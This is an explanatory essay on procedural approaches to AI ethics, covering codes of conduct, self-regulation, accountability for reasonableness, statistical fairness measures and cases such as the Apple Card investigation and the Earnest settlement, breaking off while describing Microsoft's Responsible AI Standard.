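# Procedural approaches to AI ethics: codes of conduct, internal safeguards, explainable AI and the gap between principle and enforcement

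## What a procedural approach to AI ethics is

A procedural approach to AI ethics means judging an AI system mainly by how people make decisions about it: whether someone reviewed it before release, what reasons they recorded, what explanation they give to the people it affects, and whether those people can object and get a result. A substantive approach starts instead from a view about which outcomes or actions are right, for example that a lender must not disadvantage women. Supporters of the procedural approach can agree that many outcomes are wrong, but people disagree about which ones, often for good reasons, and companies and public bodies have to act before the disagreement ends. Philosophers use the term proceduralism for the view that, where people disagree about what is right, whether a decision is acceptable should depend mainly on how it was made. Its best-known version for institutions,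 accountability for reasonableness, grew out of disputes over which treatments a health system should pay for.

A procedure can protect people by putting an ethical principle into practice, or it can produce only paperwork. Which happens depends largely on whether anyone enforces it.

### A refused loan

A lender might use an AI model, trained on the records of past borrowers, to score credit applications and refuse anyone whose score falls below a threshold. Banks do use AI to decide whether to grant consumers credit and at what interest rate, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) noted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. Rejected applicants often cannot tell why the system produced its answer, so they cannot easily tell whether discrimination played a part.

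The substantive question is whether the refusal was fair, which requires a standard of fairness. Fairness might mean that applicants with the same credit history get the same answer, or that the lender approves women and men at the same rate. If women in the lender's market have shorter credit histories on average, perhaps because mortgages tend to carry only the husband's name, a lender that meets the first standard will probably fail to meet the second.

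The procedural questions are whether anyone tested the model before the lender started using it, whether the lender can say why it refused this applicant, and whether a person can review the case and reverse the decision. An outsider can answer most of these without choosing between the two standards of fairness, which is much of the appeal of the procedural approach. Procedural and substantive questions are not perfectly separate, since a reviewer who tests a model for bias has to make a substantive choice about how to measure it.

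The two kinds of question had different answers in the case of the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs making the lending decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Its statisticians ran a regression analysis on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The Department found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or of disparate impact, the legal term for a policy that looks neutral but produces unequal outcomes for a protected group.

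The bank's outcomes passed the legal test, but its procedure had plain faults. It could explain every disputed decision when the Department asked, yet a customer service agent could not explain the difference in limits to the entrepreneur, and cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms. The legal test, which compares applicants with equal credit characteristics, is also narrower than the substantive question. The Department observed that women and minorities in the United States still generally qualify for less credit, at higher cost, than white men, and the test does not change that inequality.

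A system can also produce equal results without a fair procedure. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the example of a hiring system that recommends every group at the same rate but offers applicants no way to correct a result. The paper also considers structure, meaning who sets the system's objectives and which groups have a voice in building it. The refused borrower might get a prompt, honest explanation and a proper appeal, yet have had no part in shaping the lender's idea of a good customer.

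### The spread of codes of conduct

Most organisations that took up AI ethics began by publishing a code of conduct, a statement of the principles they say they will follow. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), the review that later writers cite most often, collected 84 documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, 88% of them released after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84, but the reviewers found enough overlap to call it a convergence.

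The documents agreed mostly on the names of the principles. Some used "fairness" to mean preventing bias in data or models, others to mean equality or inclusion, and others to mean a right to appeal a decision or obtain redress. A lender could therefore promise "fairness" and mean something substantive, something procedural, or both. Jobin and her co-authors found that the documents differed on how to interpret the principles, why they matter, which issues and actors they apply to, and how to put them into practice. It was also unclear which principle should take priority in a conflict and who should enforce any of them.

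A later review, *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022), found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 200 documents, 64.5% of them dated from 2017 to 2019. Some 98% contained guidelines without legal force, 24% proposed self-regulation or voluntary commitments, and only 27% offered practical tools for carrying out the principles. One team member made all the final classifications, so they are consistent but depend on one person's judgement. *Worldwide AI Ethics* also repeats an earlier review's comparison of how two documents treat privacy. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards treated it as compatible with gathering information beyond what people had consented to share, while an Indian strategy paper held that it required making the public aware enough to consent effectively.

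Companies still publish codes, though the pace has slowed. *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, the World Benchmarking Alliance's assessment of 200 large technology companies, found that 77 had public AI principles. Nine of those companies reported their principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 first-time reporters the year before.

### Self-regulation and its three practices

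Codes of conduct are part of self-regulation, in which a company or industry writes, applies and checks its own rules. There is a reasonable case for this in *From self-regulation to legal compliance* (Floridi, 2021), which argues that companies could in theory act with more insight and speed than legislators, and prepare themselves for later laws. But Floridi, a philosopher who sat on two of Google's advisory councils, concluded that self-regulation did not work in practice. This is a participant's judgment rather than a measurement, but he had thought self-regulation was worth trying.

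In *What is AI Ethics?* (2023), the philosopher Suzana Alpsancar sorts AI ethics into three practices. Alpsancar first distinguishes industrial self-regulation from democratic self-regulation, in which the people who live under the rules also help make them. Under industrial self-regulation, for example, a borrower who is refused a loan has no part in making the lender's code.

The first practice is setting rules, which produces codes of conduct. A company's code rests on its commitment to itself, so nobody can sue the company for breaking it. Alpsancar points out that there are no agreed rules about who may declare a code, whom it binds, or what happens when someone ignores it.

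The next step is to follow the rules, through what Alpsancar calls value-oriented development. Engineers try to build the stated values into the product, and some companies hire ethics staff to help. A value doesn't determine a design, so the lender's team has to choose what "fairness" will mean, such as a maximum gap in approval rates between groups, and another team could defend a different reading. Alpsancar also describes this practice as "enforcing" the rules, but here the company enforces them on itself. From here on, "enforcement" means action by someone who can impose consequences on the company.

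The remaining practice is checking compliance through ethics boards and audits. Audits are structured checks against stated criteria, done by a company's own staff or by outsiders. Alpsancar's main example is the Oversight Board at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Since 2020, the board has reviewed decisions about removing users' posts. Its members come from outside Meta and its finances are separate, but Meta created it. Critics say it draws attention to the removal of posts and away from the algorithms that decide what users see.

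Alpsancar concludes that these practices cannot give AI development real ethical direction while the companies hold the power and no regulation backs the rules. The argument draws on other scholars' criticisms and does not measure what any code or board changed, so it gives reasons to expect failure but does not show how often it happens.

All three practices rely on procedural safeguards, which are required steps, such as a review, record, notice or appeal, meant to prevent or correct bad decisions. Governments use them as well. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) cites a 2024 White House budget office memorandum that required US federal agencies to provide notice, human consideration and remedies when AI contributed to an adverse decision.

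Several safeguards depend on someone being able to say why the system produced its output. Explainable AI (XAI) methods are meant to show this, for instance by listing the factors that lowered an applicant's score. Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, warn against treating explainability as valuable in itself, because explanations are not always useful or wanted. On a procedural approach, explanations are valuable for what people can do with them. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, adds that what matters is being able to explain the decision. An organisation can keep this ability even with an opaque system, provided it does not reduce its staff to checking outputs.

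### From principle to enforcement

The lender's promise of fairness helps the refused applicant only if a series of steps connects them: a principle, a code, an internal procedure, an explanation, a challenge and a correction, all backed by enforcement.

A principle has to rule something out. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) compares principles to the provisions of a constitution, which give general orientation and leave communities to write more specific standards. On that reading, principles can be vague as long as someone writes those standards. That work should start with the code of conduct, which has to bind identifiable people to something they could fail to do. Otherwise each department interprets the principles in its own way. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes this happening even under common corporate policies, with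 units of one company reading fairness or transparency differently according to region, sector and experience.

An internal procedure needs someone who examines the right things before release, including the training data, and has the authority to stop the launch. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that used records of earlier admissions to build a program for sorting applications in the 1980s. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. A lender that trains a model on its loan officers' old decisions runs the same risk. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has made these checks. Only 24 of the 200 companies in the World Benchmarking Alliance's assessment explained how they govern AI internally, and none showed proof of a comprehensive human rights impact assessment, a written analysis of whose rights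 a system may harm. Some companies may do this work without publishing it.

The explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the refusal, and the applicant has to be able to use it. If a notice cites low income when the model gave most weight to something else, the applicant will try to fix the wrong problem. The explanation also has to reach the right person. Goldman Sachs gave the regulator the reasons for its credit decisions, but the complainants stayed confused. US law did not require the bank to do more for most of them, since lenders must explain a denial of credit but not the size of a credit limit.

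People who challenge a model's decision need to know how to do so, to get an answer soon and to have a reviewer who is free to reject the model's output. Reviewers can easily lose that freedom. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites the finding that staff may "rubber stamp" what a computer has prepared because they lack the time, context or skill to do otherwise. An appeal to a reviewer who does this repeats the original decision.

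Correction means that the lender changes the decision when a challenge succeeds and, if the model is at fault, also repairs the model for applicants who never complained. In the Apple Card case, the bank reviewed the limits of two couples whose complaints had spread on Twitter, one of them an Apple co-founder and his wife, and within days raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. It dropped the six-month wait at the same time. The bank could evidently have offered quick reviews from the start, but it corrected these limits because of public embarrassment, not through its own procedure.

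Enforcement requires a body with the power to investigate and impose penalties. In a case close to that of the imagined lender, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI models in its lending decisions (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions, and had sent refusal notices so inaccurate that applicants could not understand their own creditworthiness. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest agreed to drop that variable, adopt written policies and a governance structure for its AI, and report regularly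 to the state. No court tested the allegations, but the settlement shows that an outside authority can make a company build the internal procedures it lacked.

Such an authority can also stop enforcing a rule. The Federal Trade Commission, like other federal agencies, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Civil rights and community groups sued in October over the federal consumer finance regulator's narrowing of its equal-credit rules (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Colorado is adding procedural duties. From 1 January 2027, its banks must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Those rights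 will not help if the data is correct and a bank using AI still refuses one group far more often than another, and the federal agencies that once pursued such cases no longer do.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Philosophical argument can establish whether a sound procedure would justify a decision that some people think wrong, but not whether anyone follows the procedure. Company documents and statutes show what organisations have promised or must do, and who bears the duty. For the explanation link, a mathematical proof can establish limits on what a method can deliver, however well-meaning the company, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

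Experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by comparing the decisions of reviewers who receive an explanation with those of reviewers who don't, but volunteers in a study have less at stake than a loan officer with a quota. Interviews and surveys reveal motives inside companies. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites surveys in which AI developers generally understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work and reported pressure to put performance and innovation first. People may describe their own workplace too favorably, or too harshly because of a grievance, so their accounts are better evidence of how a procedure fails than of how often it fails.

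To learn how often companies do what a pledge or law requires, one has to count the companies that complied, and those counts depend on what outsiders can observe. Case histories, such as the Apple Card report, follow a single decision along the whole chain, but cases come to light unevenly. Most of the people who complained about that card had never had trouble getting credit before, and complained because the result surprised them. Applicants who are used to refusals have less reason to be surprised, so their cases may never be recorded.

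## The philosophical case for procedures, and the objections

### Two faults in principlism

The lists of principles in AI codes come largely from medicine. Medical ethicists developed principlism, which guides decisions by a short list of general principles. The best-known list, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, has four: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. Writers on AI often keep these four and add explicability, which covers understanding how a system works and knowing who is responsible for it.

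Critics say that general principles hide disagreement and give no way to trade one value against another. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup, 2021) illustrates both faults with the contact-tracing apps of the Covid-19 pandemic. The apps recorded which phones had been close together, so that people could learn they had met someone infected. Some governments wanted to collect the records in a central database so that researchers could also use them to study the pandemic. Legal and security experts objected that this put privacy at risk.

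Almost everyone in that dispute would accept the principle of beneficence, but their agreement on it only hid their disagreement about how far privacy is part of a good life. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, makes the same criticism of "fairness" and "dignity", calling them "essentially contested concepts". Reasonable people interpret such words differently because they hold different political and philosophical beliefs, and their interpretations lead to different requirements in practice.

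Even if everyone means the same thing by each word, principles still have to be traded off against each other. A list that includes both privacy and public health gives no guidance on how much of one to give up for the other. Mittelstadt points out that there is no universally accepted ranking of principles, and that consensus on a principle does not justify the specific rules that someone later derives from it. Each rule needs its own defence, so the overlap that Jobin and her co-authors found among 84 documents does not justify any particular lender's test for bias.

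Principlists do have an answer to the problem of trade-offs. Andes, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *A Rossian Method for Applying Principles in AI*, draw on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that each duty binds us unless a weightier one conflicts with it. When two principles conflict, we should reflect on the case and follow whichever seems stronger. Their example is a proposal for street lampposts with cameras and microphones, which could detect gunshots and identify suspects but would record passers-by without their consent. They judge that autonomy outweighs beneficence here, so a city should not install the lampposts. They accept that others may weigh the duties differently, but reply that the method at least narrows the argument to a clear conflict.

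This is a fair defence of the method as a way of thinking. But the city has to decide whether to install the lampposts, and a resident who cares more about gun crime is given no reason to accept the decision except that the officials had a different intuition.

### The comparison with medicine

Principlism has had real influence in medicine, which might suggest that AI ethics only needs time. Mittelstadt gives four reasons to doubt this.

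Doctors share the aim of promoting their patients' health and have fiduciary duties, both legal and professional, to put those patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A company's main fiduciary duties are to its shareholders, so an engineer who speaks up for refused applicants may be arguing against the employer's interest.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, focused on professional conduct and benefiting patients. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed atrocities and abuses in research on human subjects, and the profession gradually gave more weight to patients' autonomy. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what a good developer does.

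Third, medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents from earlier cases. Methods for building values into software also exist, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.

The last difference is accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim and lose their licence, but software engineers in most countries need no licence and can keep working after a professional society expels them. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless the organisation built it into its culture and actively enforced it.

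Legal accountability has grown since 2019, as the Earnest settlement and Colorado's new disclosure duties show. Some of the differences between medicine and AI development are matters of degree, since hospitals face commercial pressure and medical standards have not prevented all negligence. But much of Mittelstadt's argument applies to procedures as well as principles. A company that owes no duty to the people it affects, and that nobody outside can discipline, can neglect an appeals process as easily as a code of conduct. Mittelstadt recommends treating ethics as a process, but also suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

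### Procedural justice and legitimacy

The philosophical case for procedures owes much to John Rawls, who distinguished three kinds of procedural justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

In perfect procedural justice, people know what a fair outcome would be independently of the procedure, and the procedure is certain to produce it. In Rawls's example of dividing a cake, if equal shares are fair, the person who cuts the cake takes the last piece and so will cut equal pieces.

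Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard, but no procedure is certain to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and only the guilty, yet a properly run trial can convict an innocent person.

Pure procedural justice has no standard for judging outcomes independent of the procedure itself. If people freely make a series of fair bets, whatever division of money results is fair because of how it came about. But they must actually place the bets, because showing that fair betting could have produced a division does not justify it. Similarly, a company cannot defend a launch by saying that a proper review would have approved it.

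A lender could face any of these situations, depending on what it means by fairness. If fairness means equal approval rates for women and men, the lender can guarantee it by setting a separate cut-off for each group, though the law may not allow that. If fairness means approving exactly the applicants who would repay, every procedure is imperfect, because nobody can predict repayment with certainty. If people cannot agree on what fairness means, a proceduralist might claim that a fair way of choosing a standard makes the choice fair.

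A more modest claim is that good procedures help make decisions legitimate. Nyrup calls a decision right if it is morally correct, and legitimate if someone with proper authority made it in an appropriate way. An unelected dictator who donates food during a famine does the right thing, but without legitimate authority. Someone who believes a defendant is guilty can still accept a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial. On this view, a good procedure gives people who lose a reason to accept a decision they still think is wrong.

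### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed accountability for reasonableness (A4R) for health insurers and public health systems that cannot pay for every treatment. Many people agree that patients with greater needs deserve some priority, even if the money would produce more health elsewhere, but they do not agree how much. Daniels and Sabin proposed four conditions under which people who disagree could accept a decision as legitimate:

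- Publicity: the decision-makers publish the reasons for their decision.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. Fair-minded people are those who want to find terms of cooperation that they can justify to each other.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge the decision, and the decision-makers can change it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
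- Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

A decision that meets these conditions is reasonable, though not necessarily right. The people who lose may think the decision-makers weighed the concerns badly, but they can see that the decision-makers considered the right ones. Nobody has to agree on a general ranking of values, because a committee settles each trade-off as it comes up and can vote if discussion does not produce agreement.

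Nyrup argues that digital health technology is more like public health than like a doctor treating a patient. A hospital that adopts software to flag patients at risk makes one decision for a whole population. Individual consent cannot settle the trade-offs in such decisions. A contact-tracing app works only if enough people use it. If enough people share their data, an algorithm can learn to infer personal facts about those who refused. Giving everyone a veto would let one person deprive everyone else of a benefit. Majority rule is also a problem, because some minorities have particular reasons to fear losing their privacy. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, gay activists resisted the reporting of infections by name because they expected discrimination.

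Lawmakers could therefore tell organisations how to make such decisions without first agreeing on what each principle means in detail. Some health institutions already have committees of this kind for rationing and could widen their remit. Nyrup's later talk, *General Principles vs. Procedural Values*, extends the proposal from digital health to AI regulation in general. The evidence from health care is encouraging but limited. Nyrup cites studies from several countries on whether decision-makers find A4R acceptable, but the harder test is whether the patients they turn down accept it.

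Nyrup uses the contact-tracing dispute only to illustrate disagreement, but the dispute also shows what the four conditions would require. Suppose a health agency prefers a central database to a decentralised app that keeps records on people's phones.

To meet the publicity condition, the agency would have to say what the database stores and for how long, what research it expects to do, and why a decentralised app would not be good enough. Security experts could then challenge specific claims.

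The relevance condition would allow arguments based on the hope of slowing the disease, the value of the research, the risk of a data breach and the fears of any community, however small, that has suffered surveillance. The agency would have to respond to those fears, though it would not have to give in to them. It could not justify its decision by saying that a favoured supplier had already built the database.

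Individual appeals would achieve little, since one user cannot have a decentralised app while everyone else has a centralised one. People would need a way to reopen the policy itself. For instance, the agency could commit to reviewing the policy after three months and changing the design if few people had installed the app.

Enforcement would require a court or data protection regulator with the power to make the agency publish its reasons, hold the review and delete data it should not have kept. Otherwise the agency could quietly start sharing the records with the police.

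An agency that chose the decentralised app could also meet all four conditions, so the conditions do not determine which design is better. A security expert could still think the central database was a mistake, but would know why the agency chose it and how to get the choice reconsidered.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Wong's *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* applies A4R to the choice between statistical measures of fairness. The best-known dispute over this choice concerns COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate, whatever their race.

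Both statements can be true. In a made-up example with two groups of 100 defendants, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B go on to reoffend. The software flags 50 people in group A, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 16 reoffend. It has flagged 80% of the future reoffenders in each group, and a flag is equally reliable in both, since 80% of the people flagged reoffend. But it has wrongly flagged 10 of the 50 people in group A who never reoffend, or 20%, compared with 4 of the 80 in group B, or 5%.

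The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general relationship in 2017:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times t$$

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *t* is the share of reoffenders whom the software flags. If *p* differs between two groups while *v* and *t* are the same, the false positive rates must differ, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict unless it makes prediction perfect.

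Different people care most about different measures. A judge wants to know how reliable a flag is, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants a low chance of being wrongly flagged. Changing the system to protect defendants can also reduce public safety, because the court may release more people who go on to commit violent crimes. Wong concludes that choosing a measure is first of all a political decision, and that the people it affects should have a say in it.

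Wong's version of the publicity condition requires a company to publish its measure of fairness and its reasons, and to explain in ordinary language which groups gain and which lose. If it cannot, its use of the measure is illegitimate. Wong gives Northpointe some credit for publishing its measure and reasons, although the company did so only after ProPublica criticised it. Wong's enforcement condition is also stricter than the original because it requires public regulation. A company that polices its own procedure would meet only the "voluntary" version.

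A vote is not enough either. In one experiment, researchers asked online workers to vote on which facts about a person an algorithm could fairly use, and designed the algorithm accordingly. Wong objects that voting only adds up preferences. Voters don't have to give reasons or respond to anyone else's, so the majority learns nothing from the people the algorithm would harm.

Other critics doubt that the choice of measure deserves so much attention. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes", and that those outcomes depend on the organisations that use the algorithms. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the conflict between measures looks inescapable only because researchers study the moment of decision in isolation.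 A broader analysis would include the social inequalities that make the groups differ, and reforms that might reduce those inequalities.

A panel that followed Wong's conditions could discuss all this, unless the company had asked it only to choose a measure. Nyrup suggests a further condition that would help, requiring decision-makers to ask whether a technology addresses the right problem.

### Whose standards count

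Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers a bank whose automated system turns down a customer's loan application. If the bank is accountable, it must justify the refusal and may face a sanction if its justification is inadequate. The problem is whose standards should determine what counts as adequate. If the bank's own standards apply, accountability may become a ritual that rubber-stamps the system's outputs, but using the customer's standards would let any customer reject even a careful and accurate system.

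Binns looks for an answer in public reason, the idea that people who make rules for others must justify them by principles that all reasonable people could accept. Binns borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example that even if the Pope does know God's will, that would not justify forcing atheists to live by Catholic doctrine.

Online lenders have assessed applicants using details such as whether they capitalize words correctly on a form. A lender could show that careful typists repay more often, and an applicant could reply that correlation alone is no reason to refuse anyone. Public reason gives them a shared question, which is whether the link is an accepted fact of a kind that justifies treating people differently. It does not settle that question, and Binns acknowledges that philosophers disagree about what public reason includes.

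Public reason also limits what people can complain about. Suppose landlords used to favour tenants of a certain religion, and a new scoring system removes that advantage. Those tenants will find it harder to get a home, but they cannot expect others to accept their religion as a reason for special treatment.

Binns argues that public reasoning of this kind is still worth demanding from each bank, even though discrimination law already reflects it. He points out that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that a bank may discover it is breaking the law only when it has to explain its system. Accountability supplements the law with another layer of enforcement.

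### Relevance and fair-mindedness

Binns relies on "reasonable" people and A4R on "fair-minded" ones, and critics say these words bring back the substantive disagreements that a procedure was supposed to avoid. Daniels and Sabin explain fair-mindedness mainly by comparison with footballers who accept the rules because they make for a good game. Wong reports critics' complaint that this comparison does not tell a committee which reasons to exclude. A bank's committee, for example, has to decide whether profit is a relevant reason for refusing a whole neighbourhood, and the answer depends on what its members think banks are for.

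Wong adopts a revision by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, who would require decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person can accept. In practice, this means choosing the option that is most acceptable to the people who like it least. A committee could not override the claims of vulnerable people merely because doing so was efficient overall. The revision makes the condition clearer, but it relies on the substantive view that the strongest individual complaint matters more than the total benefit, which utilitarians reject. Wong accepts that it also leaves hard cases open. With COMPAS, for example, a wrongly flagged defendant and the victim of someone a court released both have strong complaints.

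Nyrup largely concedes the point and says that working out which concerns are relevant is a substantive task. The principles in existing guidelines are a useful starting point, but the list may be too narrow because their writers have similar backgrounds and read the same literature. Values such as solidarity, harmony and emancipation rarely appear in the guidelines.

The concession does not defeat proceduralism, because people can often agree that a concern is relevant without agreeing on how much it matters. Both sides of the contact-tracing dispute could accept that privacy and public health were relevant. The method works less well when people dispute whether a concern is relevant at all, and it has little to offer those who reject its basic commitments. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, for instance, Schuster and Kilov (2025) count a moral view as reasonable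 only if it is compatible with liberal values such as individual rights and tolerance.

### Who takes part, and at what cost

Wong appeals to a principle from democratic theory that everyone significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it. For a lender, that might include people who never apply because they expect to be refused. For an AI product sold worldwide, it might include most of humanity. Someone has to decide who is included before the procedure begins, because using the procedure to decide this would require first choosing who takes part.

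Some health ethicists have added conditions to A4R that require input from everyone affected and active steps to reduce differences in knowledge and power. These conditions set goals but do not determine who sits on a committee. A better reply is that the first choice of participants need not be final. Wong notes that appeals let people who were absent from the original decision be heard. This only works if those people can find out that the decision affects them, and rejected applicants often cannot.

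Consulting many people does not by itself make a decision legitimate. Schuster and Kilov examine proposals to train AI systems on the public's moral judgments. They compare two ways of deciding whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ transplant waiting list. After a public debate and a referendum, the losing side knows what the policy was and how the votes decided it. If developers instead train a system on people's judgments about many individual cases, the participants do not know what policy it will learn or how their answers influenced it. Schuster and Kilov conclude that such training gives people who disagree with the results no moral or political reason to accept them. They make the same criticism of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour.

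Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, partly on the grounds that doing so is poorly justified, duplicates existing institutions and uses a lot of resources. The demand on resources could also make participation unfair, since people with money and free time can attend more meetings. Writers use "democratising AI" in several senses. Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, separates democratising the use of AI, its development and its governance, and asks how far each might reduce algorithmic injustice. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, argue that eight common arguments against democratising AI rest on misconceptions.

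The objection about cost applies less to A4R than to mass participation. A small committee can take evidence from affected groups, publish its reasons and hear appeals, much as a good public agency does. Even so, a lender that updates its model every month cannot hold a full deliberation each time, so it has to decide which changes are important enough to need one.

A harder objection to answer is capture, in which the organisation that a procedure is meant to control gains control of the procedure. A company that pays for a public consultation usually also chooses the question. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the results and interviewed some of the teams. They found that the project rested on several shared, mostly unspoken assumptions,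 and suggested that other forms of participation might have to come from outside the technology industry.

Proceduralists reply that a consultation that the company can ignore does not meet the conditions of A4R, however good the discussion was. This puts a heavy burden on the regulator, and companies can capture regulators too.

### Sound procedures with terrible results

A committee might follow every step and still approve something abhorrent. Nyrup mentions an algorithm that used the cost of patients' health care as a measure of how much care they needed. It systematically underestimated the needs of black patients, because the health system was spending less on them. A conscientious committee could have approved that measure, because spending records are plentiful and precise, and the flaw is not obvious until someone looks for it. Under A4R the committee would have to reconsider once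 researchers had exposed the problem, but by then many patients would have missed care.

Nyrup replies that rightness and legitimacy are connected, since people have reason to question the legitimacy of a procedure that consistently produces abhorrent outcomes. This reply works only if people can recognise an abhorrent outcome without relying on the procedure, as they can with a wrongful conviction. Daniels and Sabin sometimes make a stronger claim. In a passage Wong quotes, they write that a fair process "determines for us what counts as fair outcome", which is pure procedural justice. Anyone who holds that view has no independent standard for condemning the outcome of a fair process.

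The modest version is therefore easier to defend, but the word "consistently" allows for exceptions, and a single terrible decision may do irreversible harm. The usual remedy is to prohibit some outcomes outright, for example through a law against discrimination that no committee can set aside. Procedures then settle disputes within these substantive limits, but people still have to argue about where to set them.

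### Inquiry, virtue and mixed views

Some philosophers would give substantive ethics a larger role. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti criticises both companies that use ethical language as cover and critics who conclude from this that ethics is worthless. Bietti defends moral philosophy as a form of inquiry that can question existing practices and compare policies. A review board can examine a product fairly and carefully without asking whether the company should be in that business, a question that moral inquiry includes. But moral inquiry does not finish by a deadline or bind people who remain unconvinced, so an organisation that has to act still needs a way to decide.

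Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, emphasizes character because knowing about ethics does not seem to make people behave better. Studies have found, for example, that ethics professors behave no more ethically than other people. Hagendorff wants AI practitioners to develop four basic virtues: justice, honesty, responsibility and care. An honest engineer, for instance, will tend to admit a model's faults without a rule requiring disclosure. Two more virtues, prudence and fortitude, would help practitioners resist the biases and pressures that stop people from acting on their values.

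Procedures do depend on such people. A reviewer who finds a serious problem the day before a launch needs some courage to report it. But a sense of justice does not settle which measure of fairness an engineer should use, and equally just people could take opposite sides over COMPAS. Mittelstadt adds that developers who put the public first may suffer serious personal consequences, and that people affected by AI should not have to depend on developers' personal convictions.

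Most defenders of procedures combine them with principles. Nyrup treats principles as inputs that remind decision-makers what is at stake, and does not want to replace principlism. A lender taking this approach might start from a principle of fairness, ask a committee that includes borrowers to choose and defend a way of measuring it, and work within discrimination law. The principle would oblige the committee to consider how the lender's model treats women with short credit histories. The committee would still have to decide how much extra default risk the lender should accept to approve more of them, and publish its reasons where the women the lender refused could read and challenge them.

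## Company documents and standards: how a code becomes a procedure

Once someone has chosen a measure of fairness, a company still has to tell its engineers, managers and complaints staff how to use it. Microsoft has published unusually detailed instructions for this. They start from the six principles in its *Principles and approach*, one of which is that "AI systems should treat all people fairly". That principle is too general to test a credit model against. When it released its internal rules, Microsoft (2022) explained that it breaks each principle into goals, the outcomes teams must work towards, and each goal into requirements, the steps teams must take.

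The rules are in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2* (2022), which sets out 17 goals. Microsoft rewrote the Standard in 2026, but the 2022 edition shows more clearly how the process works because it spells out every requirement. Suppose the imagined lender adopted the 2022 edition word for word.

### From a principle to a number

Microsoft derives three goals from fairness. The first covers products that work worse for some groups, as speech recognition can, and another covers outputs that stereotype or demean people. The remaining goal, which would apply to the lender's model, covers systems that allocate resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. Teams must design these systems to minimise disparities in outcomes between demographic groups.

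The product team first lists the groups the model might disadvantage, including groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as women who have recently immigrated. It checks whether its data include enough people from each group. Then it chooses its metrics and writes down the largest difference in approval rates it will accept. Microsoft calls such limits Responsible Release Criteria.

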